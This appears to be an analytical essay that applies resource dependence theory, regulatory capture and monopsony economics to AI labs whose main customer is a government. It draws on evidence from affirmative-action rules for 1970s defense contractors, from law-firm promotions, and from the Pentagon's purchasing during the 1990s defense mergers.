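# Resource dependence, capture and monopsony: what a dominant government customer does to an AI lab

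## What the three theories say about a supplier with one dominant customer

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell to businesses, the public and governments. A government is an unusual customer because one department can buy a lab's product while another writes the rules the lab works under, decides who may buy advanced chips, or protects the lab from foreign competition.

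Three older bodies of work are the nearest guides to what we should expect of a lab if one government supplies a good part of its revenue, its access to compute (the chips and data centers on which models run) and its political protection. Resource dependence theory, from organizational sociology, explains what organizations do in terms of who controls the resources they need. Capture theory, from political economy, is about public bodies that come to serve private firms. The economics of monopsony is about markets with a single buyer. All three yield predictions about a supplier with a dominant state customer, meaning a government or government agency that buys the firm's products. Some of these predictions overlap, and others contradict each other.

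### Emerson's rule

Resource dependence theory builds on the sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). Emerson argued that power belongs to the relationship between two actors, each of which can be a person or a group. Researchers at the time tended to treat power as something a person has, so that one could rank the members of a town from strong to weak. Emerson objected that the same person may dominate one neighbor and defer to another.

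Emerson defined dependence first. Actor A's dependence on actor B grows with how much A wants the things B controls, and it shrinks as those things become easier for A to get elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts too. A's power over B is then the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Two equations join the definitions:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

P stands for power and D for dependence. A state's power over a lab equals the lab's dependence on the state, and vice versa. The two dependences are separate, so both can be large. Suppose we could score each from 0 to 10. If the lab's dependence is 8 and the state's is 3, the state has a power advantage of 5. If both are 8, neither side has an advantage, but each can still put heavy pressure on the other. If both are 1, neither has much reason to care what the other wants. Later writers call the combined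 dependence mutual dependence and the gap power imbalance.

Power in this sense is a potential that shows only when one side demands something the other does not want to do. A lab and a government could work together happily for years without revealing much about which could make the other give way. In Emerson's account, dependence in one domain can also create power in another. Someone who depends on another person for affection may go along with a crime they would otherwise refuse to commit. By the same reasoning, a state that buys software can make demands unrelated to software, and the supplier may comply because it depends on the sales.

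The weaker side can respond in two ways. It can adjust its own values until the demand hurts less, which Emerson called cost reduction, but this leaves the imbalance in place, and the next demand may be worse. Or it can change the dependences themselves. Each side depends on the other, and each dependence has two components, so there are four ways to do this. A lab under pressure from a state customer could lose interest in government business, find another source for whatever the government provides, make the government want its models more, or close off the government's alternatives, for example by agreeing with other labs to refuse the same terms. Emerson did not claim to know in general which of these would happen, and thought it depended on the case.

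### From persons to organizations

In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) applied this reasoning to firms and other organizations. They wanted an alternative to the economic explanations of why companies merge and share directors. They argued that managers seek survival, stability and autonomy, and will sometimes give up profit to get them. So understanding what an organization does, in their view, requires looking at the other organizations around it and what each controls.

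Three things determine how much one organization depends on another. The first is the importance of the resource, which combines magnitude (the share of the organization's inputs or sales that the exchange accounts for) and criticality (whether the organization could keep going without it). The second is the other party's discretion over who gets the resource and how they use it. The third is how concentrated control over the resource is, which affects whether the organization could get it from somebody else. In the university lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, Jaquette uses electricity as an example of an important resource whose supplier has little discretion. Every organization needs electricity, but an electric company cannot simply refuse to sell it, so the need does not make organizations obey the company.

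Someone can have discretion over a resource without owning it. Control can come from possessing the resource, deciding who gets access to it, actually using it, or making and enforcing the rules about who may have it. Rule-making is the route most open to governments. For example, a state that owns no advanced chips can still decide which companies may buy them.

Pfeffer and Salancik also listed the conditions under which an organization complies with an outside demand. Paraphrased, there are ten:

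- The organization knows about the demand.
- It gets some resource from the party making the demand.
- That resource matters to its operations.
- The other party controls the resource, and there is no alternative source.
- The organization does not itself control something vital to the other party.
- The other party can see what the organization does and judge whether it has complied.
- Compliance would not clash with the demands of others on whom the organization also depends.
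- The organization has no control over how the other party decides or words the demand.
- It is capable of doing what the demand requires.
- It wants to survive.

The list shows how a heavily dependent supplier might still hold out, which makes it more useful than the slogan that dependence breeds obedience. A lab's engineers may threaten to leave over a contract, so that by complying with the state the lab would lose people it cannot easily replace. The lab may have helped to draft the procurement rules. Or officials may be unable to tell from the outside whether a model behaves as they asked. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, regard the clash between demands as arguably the theory's most distinctive insight, and complain that researchers have mostly ignored it. Pfeffer and Salancik spent the first half of the book on competing demands, but when they turned to tactics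 they wrote mainly about pairs of organizations.

Dependence on outsiders affects a firm's decisions partly by changing who has power inside it. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, describes the argument that departments able to deal with an organization's most critical problems gain power within it and use that power to influence who gets the top jobs. Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing Dependence on External Organizations*, gives the example of a university that lives on federal research money. Its science faculty bring in the funds, so they have the most say over its mission. If donations and tuition replaced the federal money, the fundraising and admissions offices would gain influence and the mission would shift toward their priorities. A lab with a growing government business might change in the same way. The people who run that business would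 gain a larger voice in what the lab builds, without any official having to demand it.

### What a dependent supplier can do about it

Pfeffer and Salancik spent much of their book on how organizations escape or soften dependence. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) summarizes their advice as one rule: an organization should choose the tactic that constrains it least while still reducing uncertainty and dependence. Keeping several suppliers or customers constrains it very little, and growing large also helps. Joining a trade association takes away some freedom, and an alliance or joint venture takes away more. Co-optation, which means bringing the other side's people into the organization, is more constraining still, and a merger is the most constraining.

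An organization can also evade demands with less effort by complying in form only, restricting what outsiders learn about it, negotiating over what counts as compliance, or telling one party that another's demands prevent it from complying. It can always simply comply, but Nienhüser points out that others then see that pressure worked and try it again.

A supplier to the state cannot use every tactic for reducing dependence, since it cannot acquire its customer. Jaquette describes for-profit colleges in the United States, which depend largely on federal student aid and can neither replace it nor acquire the agency that regulates them. Instead, they join associations, lobby, and send representatives to the panels that advise on new rules. Pfeffer and Salancik treated this kind of political action as a separate tactic, in which firms that cannot reduce a dependence try to change the laws that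 create it.

Co-optation is harder to interpret than the other tactics. Davis and Cobb mention that corporations reliant on government contracts may invite former senators and cabinet members onto their boards for contacts and legitimacy. The sociologist Philip Selznick, who originated the idea, saw it as a trade in which an organization gives up some sovereignty in return for support. So when a retired general joins a lab's board, we can't tell from the appointment alone whether the lab or the Pentagon has gained an ally inside the other.

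### Capture in both directions

Resource dependence theory leaves open which side is stronger, but in the best-known form of capture theory it is the industry. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Industries want to use the state's power to coerce, which even the most powerful citizen lacks.

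Stigler's leading example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers some $5 billion or more a year. Oil refiners preferred a quota to a cash subsidy because they would have to share the cash with every new company that entered the business, while a quota kept its value for the firms already there. From this Stigler drew a general hypothesis that any industry with enough political power will use the state to keep newcomers out. Industries also seek direct subsidies, rules that restrict substitute products, and official price-fixing, but entry control is often worth more to them than money. An AI lab that followed this logic would care less about the size of its government contracts than about licensing rules or security requirements that only the largest labs could meet.

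Stigler tested the idea on state limits on truck weight in the early 1930s. Railroads disliked trucks, which were beating them on short hauls, while farmers owned nearly a million trucks. If regulation follows economic interests, limits should be looser where farms had more trucks and where rail hauls were long, since trucks threatened the railroads less there. Better highways should also mean looser limits. For four-wheel trucks, all three factors worked as expected, and together they accounted for about half of the variation across 48 states. This is decent evidence that organized interests shape rules, but weaker evidence that the regulated industry itself gets its way, because the regulated industry was trucking and the railroads helped to write the limits.

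Later economists have narrowed the claim in Stigler's article. A fifty-year reassessment in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among its five core weaknesses. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts Stigler's insight but not as an absolute rule. Rules that do some good on balance can still favor incumbents, as when the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective burdens small innovators more than large firms. Stigler also allowed for the opposite outcome, in which the state uses an industry for "alien purposes", but he treated these cases as exceptions.

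The standard name for this is now regulatory capture, meaning that a public body comes to serve the firms it oversees or buys from. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. He was writing about regulators rather than procurement officers, so applying his argument to a ministry that buys AI models is an extension. It seems reasonable because a buyer that cannot do without a firm has its own reasons to keep that firm healthy, in addition to any lobbying by the firm.

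A buyer can also capture a seller. There is no settled term for a supplier's priorities coming to follow one customer's wishes, but "customer capture" describes it. The best account of how it happens is Christensen and Bower's (1996) study of the disk drive industry, *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*. They studied why companies widely considered well managed lost their lead when the technology changed. They found that projects for powerful existing customers attracted money and momentum within these companies, while simpler technologies that at first suited only new markets got little of either. The simpler drives then improved faster than customers' needs grew, and newcomers used them to enter the main market and beat the established firms.

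Customer capture does not require a threat or a demand, which separates it from compliance in Pfeffer and Salancik's sense. In a companion article for managers, Bower and Christensen (1995) describe the ordinary questions a sensible company asks before it invests: whether customers want the product, how big the market will be, and whether the investment will be profitable. The more carefully managers ask these questions, the more closely the firm's investments match what its current customers need. A lab could therefore turn toward military uses without any official asking it to, because projects with a paying customer are easier to justify internally than projects without one.

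### A single buyer

Economists study how a dominant customer affects price. A monopsony is a market with a single buyer, which can lower the price by buying less. Suppliers have nobody else to sell to, so those that stay in the market accept less than competing buyers would have paid. If there is also only one seller, the market is a bilateral monopoly and the two sides bargain over the price, so the buyer may lose its advantage.

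Hold-up is a related problem. It occurs when a supplier invests in something that is of little use to anyone else, and the buyer then demands better terms, knowing that the supplier cannot take the investment elsewhere. For example, a lab might build a data center to a government's specifications for secret work, at a cost that no commercial client would repay. Once the center is built, the lab has far less bargaining power than it had when it could still refuse the project. A lab that expects this will ask for guarantees or build less.

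The standard example is the relation between General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. Davis and Cobb use it to illustrate Emerson's rule. General Motors could not readily get bodies in volume anywhere else, and Fisher had no other buyer of comparable size. Economists explain the same relation in terms of friction and efficiency. According to Scott and Davis in *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?*, economists assume that competition will sooner or later weed out inefficient arrangements, whereas resource dependence theorists think large organizations have a lot of slack and can keep pursuing power or safety long after doing so has stopped being profitable.

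### Six predictions

The three theories together yield six predictions about a supplier with a dominant state customer.

| Name | Prediction | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The more a supplier depends on the state customer, the more it meets demands unrelated to the product. | Resource dependence theory |
| Price | A sole buyer pays less than a competitive market would, and suppliers invest less in what only that buyer can use. | Monopsony and hold-up |
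| Leverage | A supplier the state cannot replace gains power over the state, and the state protects it. | Regulatory capture, and Emerson's rule applied to the state's own dependence |
| Avoidance | Dependent suppliers try to escape by diversifying, merging, lobbying or co-optation. | Resource dependence theory |
| Research | A dominant customer draws a supplier's research toward its own needs and away from other uses. | Customer capture |
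| Silence | Dependent suppliers stop opposing the customer in public. | Resource dependence theory, by inference |

The prediction that a supplier will keep silent has the weakest basis in the theories. Emerson did not limit power to one domain, so a customer's power can extend to whether a supplier criticizes it in public. Cost reduction would also lead to silence, since people who have persuaded themselves to accept a demand have no reason left to complain about it. But silence is hard to interpret, because a supplier that says nothing may be afraid, may agree with the customer, or may prefer to argue in private.

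The theories disagree most sharply over whether the supplier or the state is weak. In the monopsony model, the supplier is weak because it has only one possible customer, whereas in Stigler's account the industry is strong and the state ends up working for it. Both can start from a government that buys nearly all of an industry's output. Emerson's pair of equations suggests that the difference lies in how much the state depends on the supplier. The monopsony model includes the supplier's dependence on the state but assumes that the state has plenty of suppliers to choose from. Regulatory capture becomes more plausible as that assumption fails. Which prediction to expect should therefore depend on how many firms could do the work and how long the state would need to switch between them. Capture is more plausible when a state's analysts have built their work around one model than when the state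 can choose among four interchangeable labs.

The price and research predictions also conflict. Suppliers that fear hold-up should avoid investments that only the state can use, while suppliers whose attention the state has captured should invest heavily in them. Perhaps both happen at different stages, with firms drawn in while budgets grow and cautious once a buyer has squeezed them. A state that pays for the research also removes much of the risk of hold-up, so suppliers would still be drawn toward its needs but have less reason to hold back.

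A more serious problem for testing resource dependence theory is that both giving in to a dominant customer and looking for other customers are consistent with it. Nienhüser criticizes Pfeffer and Salancik for describing and illustrating the possible reactions without deriving which one will occur under which conditions. Separating the short run from the long run partly solves this, because a supplier without alternatives has to answer a demand now, whereas new customers take years to find. The theory would then be in doubt if highly dependent suppliers regularly refused demands without consequences or made no effort over many years to become less dependent, or if compliance were unrelated to dependence.

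### How well the evidence supports the theory

Resource dependence theory is widely cited but rarely tested. By 2003 Pfeffer was complaining that it had become little more than a metaphor. Wry and colleagues examined 1,772 articles that cited *The External Control of Organizations* in 29 leading management, psychology and sociology journals between 1978 and 2011. They classed 1,442 of these as ceremonial citations, meaning that the article only mentioned the idea that power or resources matter. Only 88 articles, about one in twenty, tested the theory's arguments. Another 48 made an empirical contribution, and 22 added to the theory.

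When researchers have tested the theory, the results have mostly supported it. Wry and colleagues say so themselves, except on boards of directors, where the results are mixed. Five years earlier, Nienhüser had reviewed the evidence for each proposition and judged the theory well confirmed. Later in 2013, a meta-analysis by Drees and Heugens found that dependence makes organizations more likely to merge and to form alliances, joint ventures and board ties, and that these arrangements increase their autonomy. Researchers do cite the theory far more than they test it, but these findings give little support to the suspicion that it would fail if they tested it more.

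This record is good, but many of the early tests compared whole industries, and Davis and Cobb warn that a pattern among industries need not hold for the firms in them. For example, one early result was that companies share directors with competitors more often in moderately concentrated industries. American law has forbidden competitors to share directors since 1914, so the apparent ties probably came from industry categories broad enough to group drug companies with paint makers. Similarly, Scott and Davis report that in a replication of the merger studies, the effect weakened once the researcher defined industries more narrowly.

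The other reason is that most of the evidence concerns mergers, which are not much like demands from a government. There is less evidence for the compliance prediction. Pfeffer and Salancik reported a study in which Israeli managers said how much return they would give up to invest in a development area the government had created. Managers whose firms sold more to the government were willing to give up more. This is close to the situation of interest, but the question was hypothetical. Salancik also found that American defense contractors that depended more on government orders responded better to women looking for work. Nienhüser adds surveys in which farm-equipment dealers who felt more dependent on their tractor suppliers also reported that the suppliers had more influence over them. These surveys are suggestive at best, because the measures of dependence and influence both came from the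 same dealer's impressions.

The leverage prediction also has some support. Nienhüser cites a 1995 study by Meznar and Nigh showing that companies can better resist outside demands when they control resources that matter to others, as Emerson's second equation implies.

### Why revenue share is not enough

The Israeli study measured dependence by the share of a firm's sales that went to the state. This measure captures magnitude, which is only half of what Pfeffer and Salancik meant by importance, and leaves out discretion and alternatives. It is probably adequate in an industry where the state is the only plausible buyer.

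A hypothetical lab earns 40 percent of its revenue from a government, but private customers are waiting for capacity and would take up most of what the government uses within a few months if it left. A second lab earns 2 percent of its revenue from the government and trains its models on chips it can import only under a government license. Under resource dependence theory, the second lab is in the weaker position despite its smaller share of government revenue, because it has no substitute for the license and officials can withhold it. Nienhüser makes the general point that a resource can be a very small part of what an organization uses and still be critical if the organization cannot function without it.

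A sales figure can miss dependence in other ways. If a state can tell its contractors which AI models they may use, it has discretion over income that a lab's accounts record as ordinary commercial sales. The lab's accounts also don't measure how much the state needs the lab. A lab that makes 40 percent of its sales to one agency might have little power to resist that agency's demands, or it might run a system the agency would need at least two years to replace.

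## Defense contractors and the demand to hire women in the 1970s

In the 1970s the US government wanted the firms that sold to it to hire and promote more women. The demand had nothing to do with weapons, so it is a good test of the compliance prediction. A fighter aircraft flies no better or worse when more women work for its maker, and a contractor that went along was giving its customer something other than a better product. (A 2025 order on ideological neutrality in the AI models the government buys also works through purchasing, though it concerns the product itself.)

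Executive Order 11246 of 1965 required federal contractors not to discriminate by race and to take "affirmative action" to ensure this. An amendment in October 1967 added women, but officials did little to enforce it at first. Scott and Komisar (1971), in *and Justice for ALL*, describe how the National Organization for Women (NOW) pushed for enforcement. In May 1971 NOW filed a class action against every public school system that held federal contracts. In July it demanded that the Department of Labor immediately apply Order No. 4, a set of rules for contractors, to women, and in August it began selling companies a model affirmative action plan. Serious enforcement for women started only around 1974. Contractors therefore faced a fairly new demand and could not be sure how hard the government would press it.

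### How the contractors answered

Salancik published the test in 1979. He scored how quickly American defense contractors replied to inquiries from women looking for work, and what the replies said. Pfeffer and Salancik's book had already reported the main result, a strong correlation between positive replies and dependence on the government.

In the 1979 article, Salancik measured how much the contractors and the government depended on each other. The share of a firm's sales that went to the government is a rough guide to how much the firm needed the government, while the share of a particular procurement that the firm supplied is closer to a measure of how much the government needed the firm. He also used the size of the firm's sales outside defense. The interaction of these three variables predicted how fast and how well the contractors replied, so the effect of selling heavily to the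 government depended on a firm's share of the procurement and its sales outside defense.

We would expect this from Emerson's two equations. A contractor has the most reason to respond well when it depends on government orders but supplies only a small part of what the government buys, because officials could give its share to another firm. A contractor that makes most of some item can get away with responding late or badly, even if the government is nearly its only customer. Sales outside defense are harder to interpret. They make a firm less dependent on the government, but a company with a large civilian business is also better known, which makes it a more likely target for campaigners and for officials who want to make an example of someone.

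In the companion study, Israeli managers whose firms sold more to the government were more willing to sacrifice returns for one of its projects. These managers said they would give up substantial returns, but they never had to. The American study recorded what firms actually did, which was write to the women, though a letter costs almost nothing. Neither study rules out that companies selling to a government attract managers who already agree with its aims.

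An encouraging letter to a job seeker is easy to write, and complying in form only is a standard way to evade a demand. In *The Effectiveness of Equal Employment Law and Affirmative Action Regulation*, Leonard (1985) compared the hiring goals that contractors negotiated with the government with what the firms went on to do. The goals were greatly inflated, but Leonard concluded that they were not hollow, since firms that promised more did achieve somewhat more. By analogy, an encouraging reply to a job seeker probably carried some information about the firm, though less than it appeared to.

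### What happened to employment

Better evidence comes from the annual reports that larger private employers file with the government on the race, sex and occupation of their workers. In *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment*, Leonard (1984) matched the 1974 and 1980 reports for 68,690 establishments with more than 16 million employees. About 60 percent of the establishments belonged to federal contractors. If the demand to hire women had no effect, women's share of jobs should have changed by the same amount at contractors and noncontractors.

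Women's share of employment rose faster at the contractors. White women went from 27.6 to 28.8 percent of the workforce at the average contractor establishment and from 39.4 to 40.0 percent at the average noncontractor. Black women went from 3.0 to 4.5 percent at contractors and from 4.7 to 5.9 percent at noncontractors. Contractors started with far fewer women, so some catching up might have happened anyway. Leonard therefore controlled for each group's initial share, along with industry, region, growth, size and the proportion of skilled white-collar jobs. The difference for black women hardly changed, but the difference for white women shrank by more than half and was only marginally significant.

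Compliance reviews, in which officials examined a contractor's employment record, seem to have mattered more than contractor status alone. In the same analysis, a review was associated with a further gain of 1.34 percentage points for white women and 0.66 for black women. Reviewed contractors accounted for about 17 percent of contractor employment. Averaging over reviewed and unreviewed firms, Leonard put the total effect at 0.47 points for white women and 0.42 for black women. In a workforce of 1,000, that is about five more white women and four more black women after six years. Relative to the jobs each group already had, the gain was 2 percent for white women and 11 percent for black women.

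The result for white women depends on the statistical model. Leonard (1984), in *Employment and Occupational Advance Under Affirmative Action*, applied a different model to the same establishments. He again found a small gain from contractor status, but reviews now reduced white women's share. Effects within occupations were mixed and often negative. Leonard suggests this was because reviewers compared a firm with its own previous year rather than with its industry. Women were entering the labor force in large numbers, so almost any firm could show an improvement without trying.

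A later study, *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (Kurtulus 2015), followed more than 100,000 firms over a much longer period, from 1973 to 2003, and compared each firm with itself before and after it gained or lost contractor status. This controls for lasting differences between firms that win contracts and firms that don't. Averaged over the three decades, becoming a contractor raised black women's share of jobs by 0.041 percentage points, a little under 1 percent of their 1973 share. It raised Native American women's share by 0.008 percentage points, nearly 4 percent of a tiny base. It had no clear effect for Hispanic or Asian women, and white women's share fell.

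| Comparison | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Leonard, 1974–1980, no controls | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| Leonard, with controls, contractor status only | +0.24 | +0.31 |
| Leonard, with controls, including reviews | +0.47 | +0.42 |
| Leonard, alternative model, contractor status only | +0.25 | +0.14 |
| Kurtulus, average effect of becoming a contractor, 1973–2003 | −0.12 | +0.04 |

*Extra change in the group's share of all jobs at contractors, in percentage points.*

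The two economists' findings differ less than they appear to in the table. Kurtulus also estimated the effect year by year and found that contractors pulled ahead of other firms in employing white women during the 1970s and early 1980s, the period Leonard studied. The average is negative because it includes the two decades that followed.

These numbers are small for such a controversial program, perhaps because the government pressed harder on race than on sex. In Leonard's main analysis, black men's share rose 14 percent from its initial level, more than black women's and much more than white women's. To explain the difference, Leonard points to the shorter history of the rules for women and the makeup of the bureaucracies that enforced them.

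A more serious difficulty for resource dependence theory is that Leonard and Kurtulus recorded whether a firm was a contractor, but not how much it depended on its contracts. In Leonard's data, a single contract or subcontract worth $50,000 was enough to put every plant a company owned in the contractor group, though such a company hardly depends on the government. The employment studies therefore show that a demand attached to a purchase can change actual hiring, but not that the effect grows with dependence. Among the evidence on American contractors, only Salancik's shows compliance rising with dependence, and it is based on letters. None of these researchers tested whether the most dependent contractors hired the most women.

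### Penalties, size and visibility

The government almost never used its power to cancel contracts or to debar firms (bar them from future contracts), though contractors may still have simply been obeying the law. By the early 1980s, the government had debarred 26 firms, the first outside construction in 1974. Officials completed at least 27,000 reviews between 1973 and 1981, so roughly one in a thousand led to debarment. Back pay was more common. Between 1969 and 1976, reviews produced 331 settlements worth about $61 million, or $185,000 per company, though a few large settlements raised that average. Government auditors warned in 1975 that contractors might conclude nobody intended to enforce the program.

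Debarment was rare, but Kurtulus cites survey evidence that the fear of lawsuits and debarment was a strong deterrent even without a review. That fear is hard to separate from dependence, because debarment only takes away the government's business. It would ruin a company that sells nine-tenths of its output to the Pentagon but barely affect one with a single small contract. Fear of debarment should therefore rise with dependence, and may well be how dependence influenced these firms. The law alone cannot easily explain why contractors under the same rules replied so differently to the same kind of inquiry.

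It could do so if officials watched the most dependent firms more closely. This is plausible because, before 1978, the agencies that bought from contractors did much of the inspecting. The Department of Defense carried out nearly half of all compliance reviews until the Department of Labor took over the work. So a weapons maker's customer often also checked how many women it employed. One of Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions for compliance is that the other party can see whether an organization has complied, and defense contractors met that condition better than most.

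The contractor effect survived controls for size, which could otherwise have explained it because large firms tend both to have formal personnel departments and to win contracts. In Leonard's sample, contractors that officials later reviewed had an average of 745 workers, against 239 at the others. But the size of the establishment made little difference. The simple comparison between contractors and noncontractors became weaker when Leonard gave larger establishments more weight, which suggests that the program changed small workplaces more than big ones. Plants that were a company's only site increased their share of women more slowly than plants that belonged to larger corporations.

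Public visibility is harder to rule out. In a separate study of how officials picked firms for review, Leonard found that establishments with very few women or minority workers were not significantly more likely to be reviewed. A well-known firm may have had its own reasons to look progressive, with or without a federal contract. Ingram and Simons, in *Institutional and resource dependence determinants of responsiveness to work-family issues*, used a national survey of American organizations to study which employers responded to workers' family needs. They found that general social expectations and demands from important exchange partners each helped explain the differences. Salancik's contractors were probably under both pressures too, so the government's demands are unlikely to account for their whole response.

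The evidence counts against two other explanations. Contractors and noncontractors grew at about the same rate, 2 to 3 percent a year, so it does not seem that government money let contractors expand and take on extra staff they did not need. Nor does it seem that firms already friendly to women chose to become contractors. Leonard found that establishments with more white men in 1974 were more likely to be contractors in 1980, and Kurtulus found hardly any sign that firms were changing their workforce in the two years before they gained a contract.

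### Law firms and their clients

Private customers cannot debar a supplier or issue an executive order, so if dependence on them has similar effects, the government's legal powers cannot be the whole explanation. In *Interorganizational Determinants of Promotion*, Beckman and Phillips (2005) studied 187 large American law firms and 2,714 of their corporate clients in the late 1990s. They asked whether a law firm promoted more women to partner when a client had a woman as chief executive, head of its legal department or board member.

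The number of women partners at an average law firm grew by about 4.5 percent a year when the client had no woman as head of its legal department, as chief executive or on its board. A woman heading the legal department raised that rate to 6.6 percent, and a woman chief executive raised it to 6.9 percent. A woman on the board added about 0.7 percentage points, though that estimate is less certain. A firm with 14 women partners would need 15 years to reach 28 at the 4.5 percent rate, and about 10 years at 6.6 or 6.9 percent.

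The closer parallel with Salancik is that a woman chief executive at a client had less effect when the law firm had more clients. When a law firm had one client in the data, a woman chief executive at that client added 9.5 points to the annual growth in women partners. For a firm with 20 clients, the same model implies an increase of about 2.8 points. The effect of women on a client's board also shrank, from 2.9 points to about 0.6. The effect of a woman heading the legal department did not depend on how many clients the firm had. The head of the legal department deals with the outside lawyers all the time and largely decides whether to keep them, so direct contact may provide some of the influence that otherwise comes from the firm's dependence on the client.

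Beckman and Phillips also tested other explanations. Clients led by women did not increase the number of men or of racial minorities who made partner, so general growth or a broader push for diversity does not explain the result. The law firms these clients used also did not have more women partners in the same year, as they would have if the clients had chosen sympathetic firms from the start. The main weakness is that few clients were led by women. Only 2 percent of the observations involved a woman chief executive, and the estimate for law firms with a single client rests on a small part of those.

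Some clients, such as International Paper, explicitly pressed their outside law firms to adopt diversity practices. But Beckman and Phillips argue that clients can influence firms without asking, because a law firm that wants to keep a client led by women may promote more women.

### When the contract or the pressure ends

If firms comply only to get contracts, they should stop complying when they lose them. Kurtulus could test this because firms often moved in and out of government work. About one contractor in ten dropped out each year, and the average spell lasted 5.9 years. None of the groups that had gained saw their share fall in the two periods after a contract ended, and the shares of black women and Native American women kept rising.

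Leonard had noticed something similar in the 1970s data and found it puzzling. Establishments that stopped being contractors between 1974 and 1980 had done more for women than those that stayed. A firm that found the obligation too expensive should have left before incurring the cost. Reviews did not seem to drive firms away either, since 3.4 percent of reviewed contractors had left by 1980, compared with 11.8 percent of the rest.

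Part of the explanation may be that a firm changes its routines to comply, for example by advertising in new places and training its managers differently, and then has no particular reason to spend effort changing them back. Kurtulus adds that working with women and minorities can reduce prejudice, and that the people a firm has already hired serve as contacts and role models for later applicants. But a company that has just lost a contract may also keep up its record because it intends to bid for another. Two periods is too short a time to tell whether the change is lasting or the company is only waiting to bid again.

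The gains were less secure once the government lost interest in them. In 1973 black women's share of jobs was 0.05 points higher at contractors than at comparable noncontractors, and by 1983 the gap had grown to 0.24 points. The Reagan administration then tried to rescind the executive order, failed, and weakened its enforcement instead. The office responsible lost a tenth of its staff and a fifth of its budget between 1979 and 1985, and rarely imposed penalties. During the 1980s the gap for black women fell below its 1973 level. Kalev and Dobbin (2006), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, still described the evidence on the years after 1980 as sparse, and some of the decline may mean that other employers were catching up. But contractors still needed the government's money in those years, and military spending was rising. Officials could use that dependence to change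 how firms hired, but it had much less effect once they stopped using it.

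## The defense mergers of the 1990s and the prices the Pentagon paid

Customers more often demand lower prices than make demands about hiring. The price prediction has two parts, one about what a sole buyer pays and one about how much its suppliers invest. The American defense industry is a good test because the Pentagon is the main customer for many weapons and the only one for some. In the 1990s the Pentagon expected budget cuts and encouraged a wave of mergers, which left it with far fewer large firms to buy from. If its position as dominant buyer keeps prices down, losing some of its suppliers should not have raised the prices it paid by much.

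### How a sole buyer lowers the price

Suppose the Pentagon buys a spare part that nobody else wants. Each extra part is worth less to it than the one before, and the Qth part is worth 100 − Q dollars. Suppliers' costs rise with output because making more requires overtime and less efficient plants, so they will supply Q parts only at a price of at least 10 + Q dollars each.

If many buyers competed for the parts, they would bid up the price until the last part was worth exactly what it cost to make. Then 100 − Q = 10 + Q, which gives 45 parts at $55 each.

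A sole buyer does better by stopping earlier. It can get 30 parts for $40 each, but to get a 31st it has to pay $41 for every part, including the 30 it could have had for $40. The 31st part therefore adds $71 to the bill and is worth only $69. In general, the bill is (10 + Q) × Q, and one more part adds about 10 + 2Q. Setting this equal to the value of the last part, 100 − Q, gives Q = 30 and a price of $40. The buyer goes without 15 parts that were worth more than they cost to make, because buying them would raise the price of the other 30.

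How far the price falls below the value of the last part depends on how strongly suppliers respond to price. Call the value V and the price P. The buyer stops where V equals the price of one more part plus the increase it has to pay on all the others:

V = P + Q × (dP/dQ)

Subtracting P from both sides and dividing by P gives the markdown rule:

(V − P) / P = (Q / P) × (dP/dQ) = 1 / elasticity of supply

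The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which suppliers raise output when the price rises by 1 percent. In the example V is 70 and P is 40, so the left side is 30/40, or 0.75. Suppliers make one more part for each $1 rise in price, so the elasticity is 40/30, and one divided by that is also 0.75.

The rule also helps explain the prediction about investment. Just after a buyer cuts its price, contractors still have their factories and engineers, so supply barely responds and the gap between value and price can be large. Over ten years, factories wear out and engineers find other work, so a buyer that pushes its price as low as it can in the short run will have fewer suppliers later. If the elasticity of supply rose to 4 over that period, the gap would shrink to 25 percent of the price.

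Other customers protect suppliers in the same way. Suppose airlines would buy any number of these parts at $55. No supplier would then accept $40 from the Pentagon, or anything else below $55, but at $55 the Pentagon could buy as many parts as it wanted. Supply to the Pentagon would be infinitely elastic, so the markdown would be zero. This works only if the airlines want the same product. If a supplier had to spend $10 a part adapting it for them, it would accept anything above $45 from the Pentagon. Frontier labs have plenty of other customers, so monopsony is unlikely to be the reason they have offered their models to federal agencies almost free.

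### When there is only one seller as well

Now suppose all the suppliers merge and their costs stay the same. Facing many small buyers, the merged firm would hold back output to raise the price. Its revenue is (100 − Q) × Q, so one more part adds 100 − 2Q in revenue. The firm produces until this equals its marginal cost of 10 + Q, which again gives 30 parts, but at $70 each.

| Market | Parts | Price | Total spending | Buyers' gain | Suppliers' gain |
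|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many buyers, many sellers | 45 | $55 | $2,475 | $1,012.50 | $1,012.50 |
| Sole buyer, many sellers | 30 | $40 | $1,200 | $1,350 | $450 |
| Many buyers, sole seller | 30 | $70 | $2,100 | $450 | $1,350 |

*A buyer's gain is what the parts are worth to it minus what it pays. A supplier's gain is what it receives minus what the parts cost to make.*

In a bilateral monopoly, a sole buyer faces a sole seller, and neither can set the price alone. Bargaining can put the price anywhere from $40 to $70, depending on which side is better able to wait or walk away. Trading 45 parts would also raise their combined gain from $1,800 to $2,025. So a merger of suppliers need not reduce output, and we cannot tell from economic theory alone whether it will raise the price the buyer pays.

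### What happened after the mergers

Four deals did most to reshape the industry. Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and in 1997 Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas and Raytheon acquired the defense businesses of Hughes Aircraft and Texas Instruments. Between 1990 and 2000, the five largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract spending rose from 21.7 to 31.3 percent.

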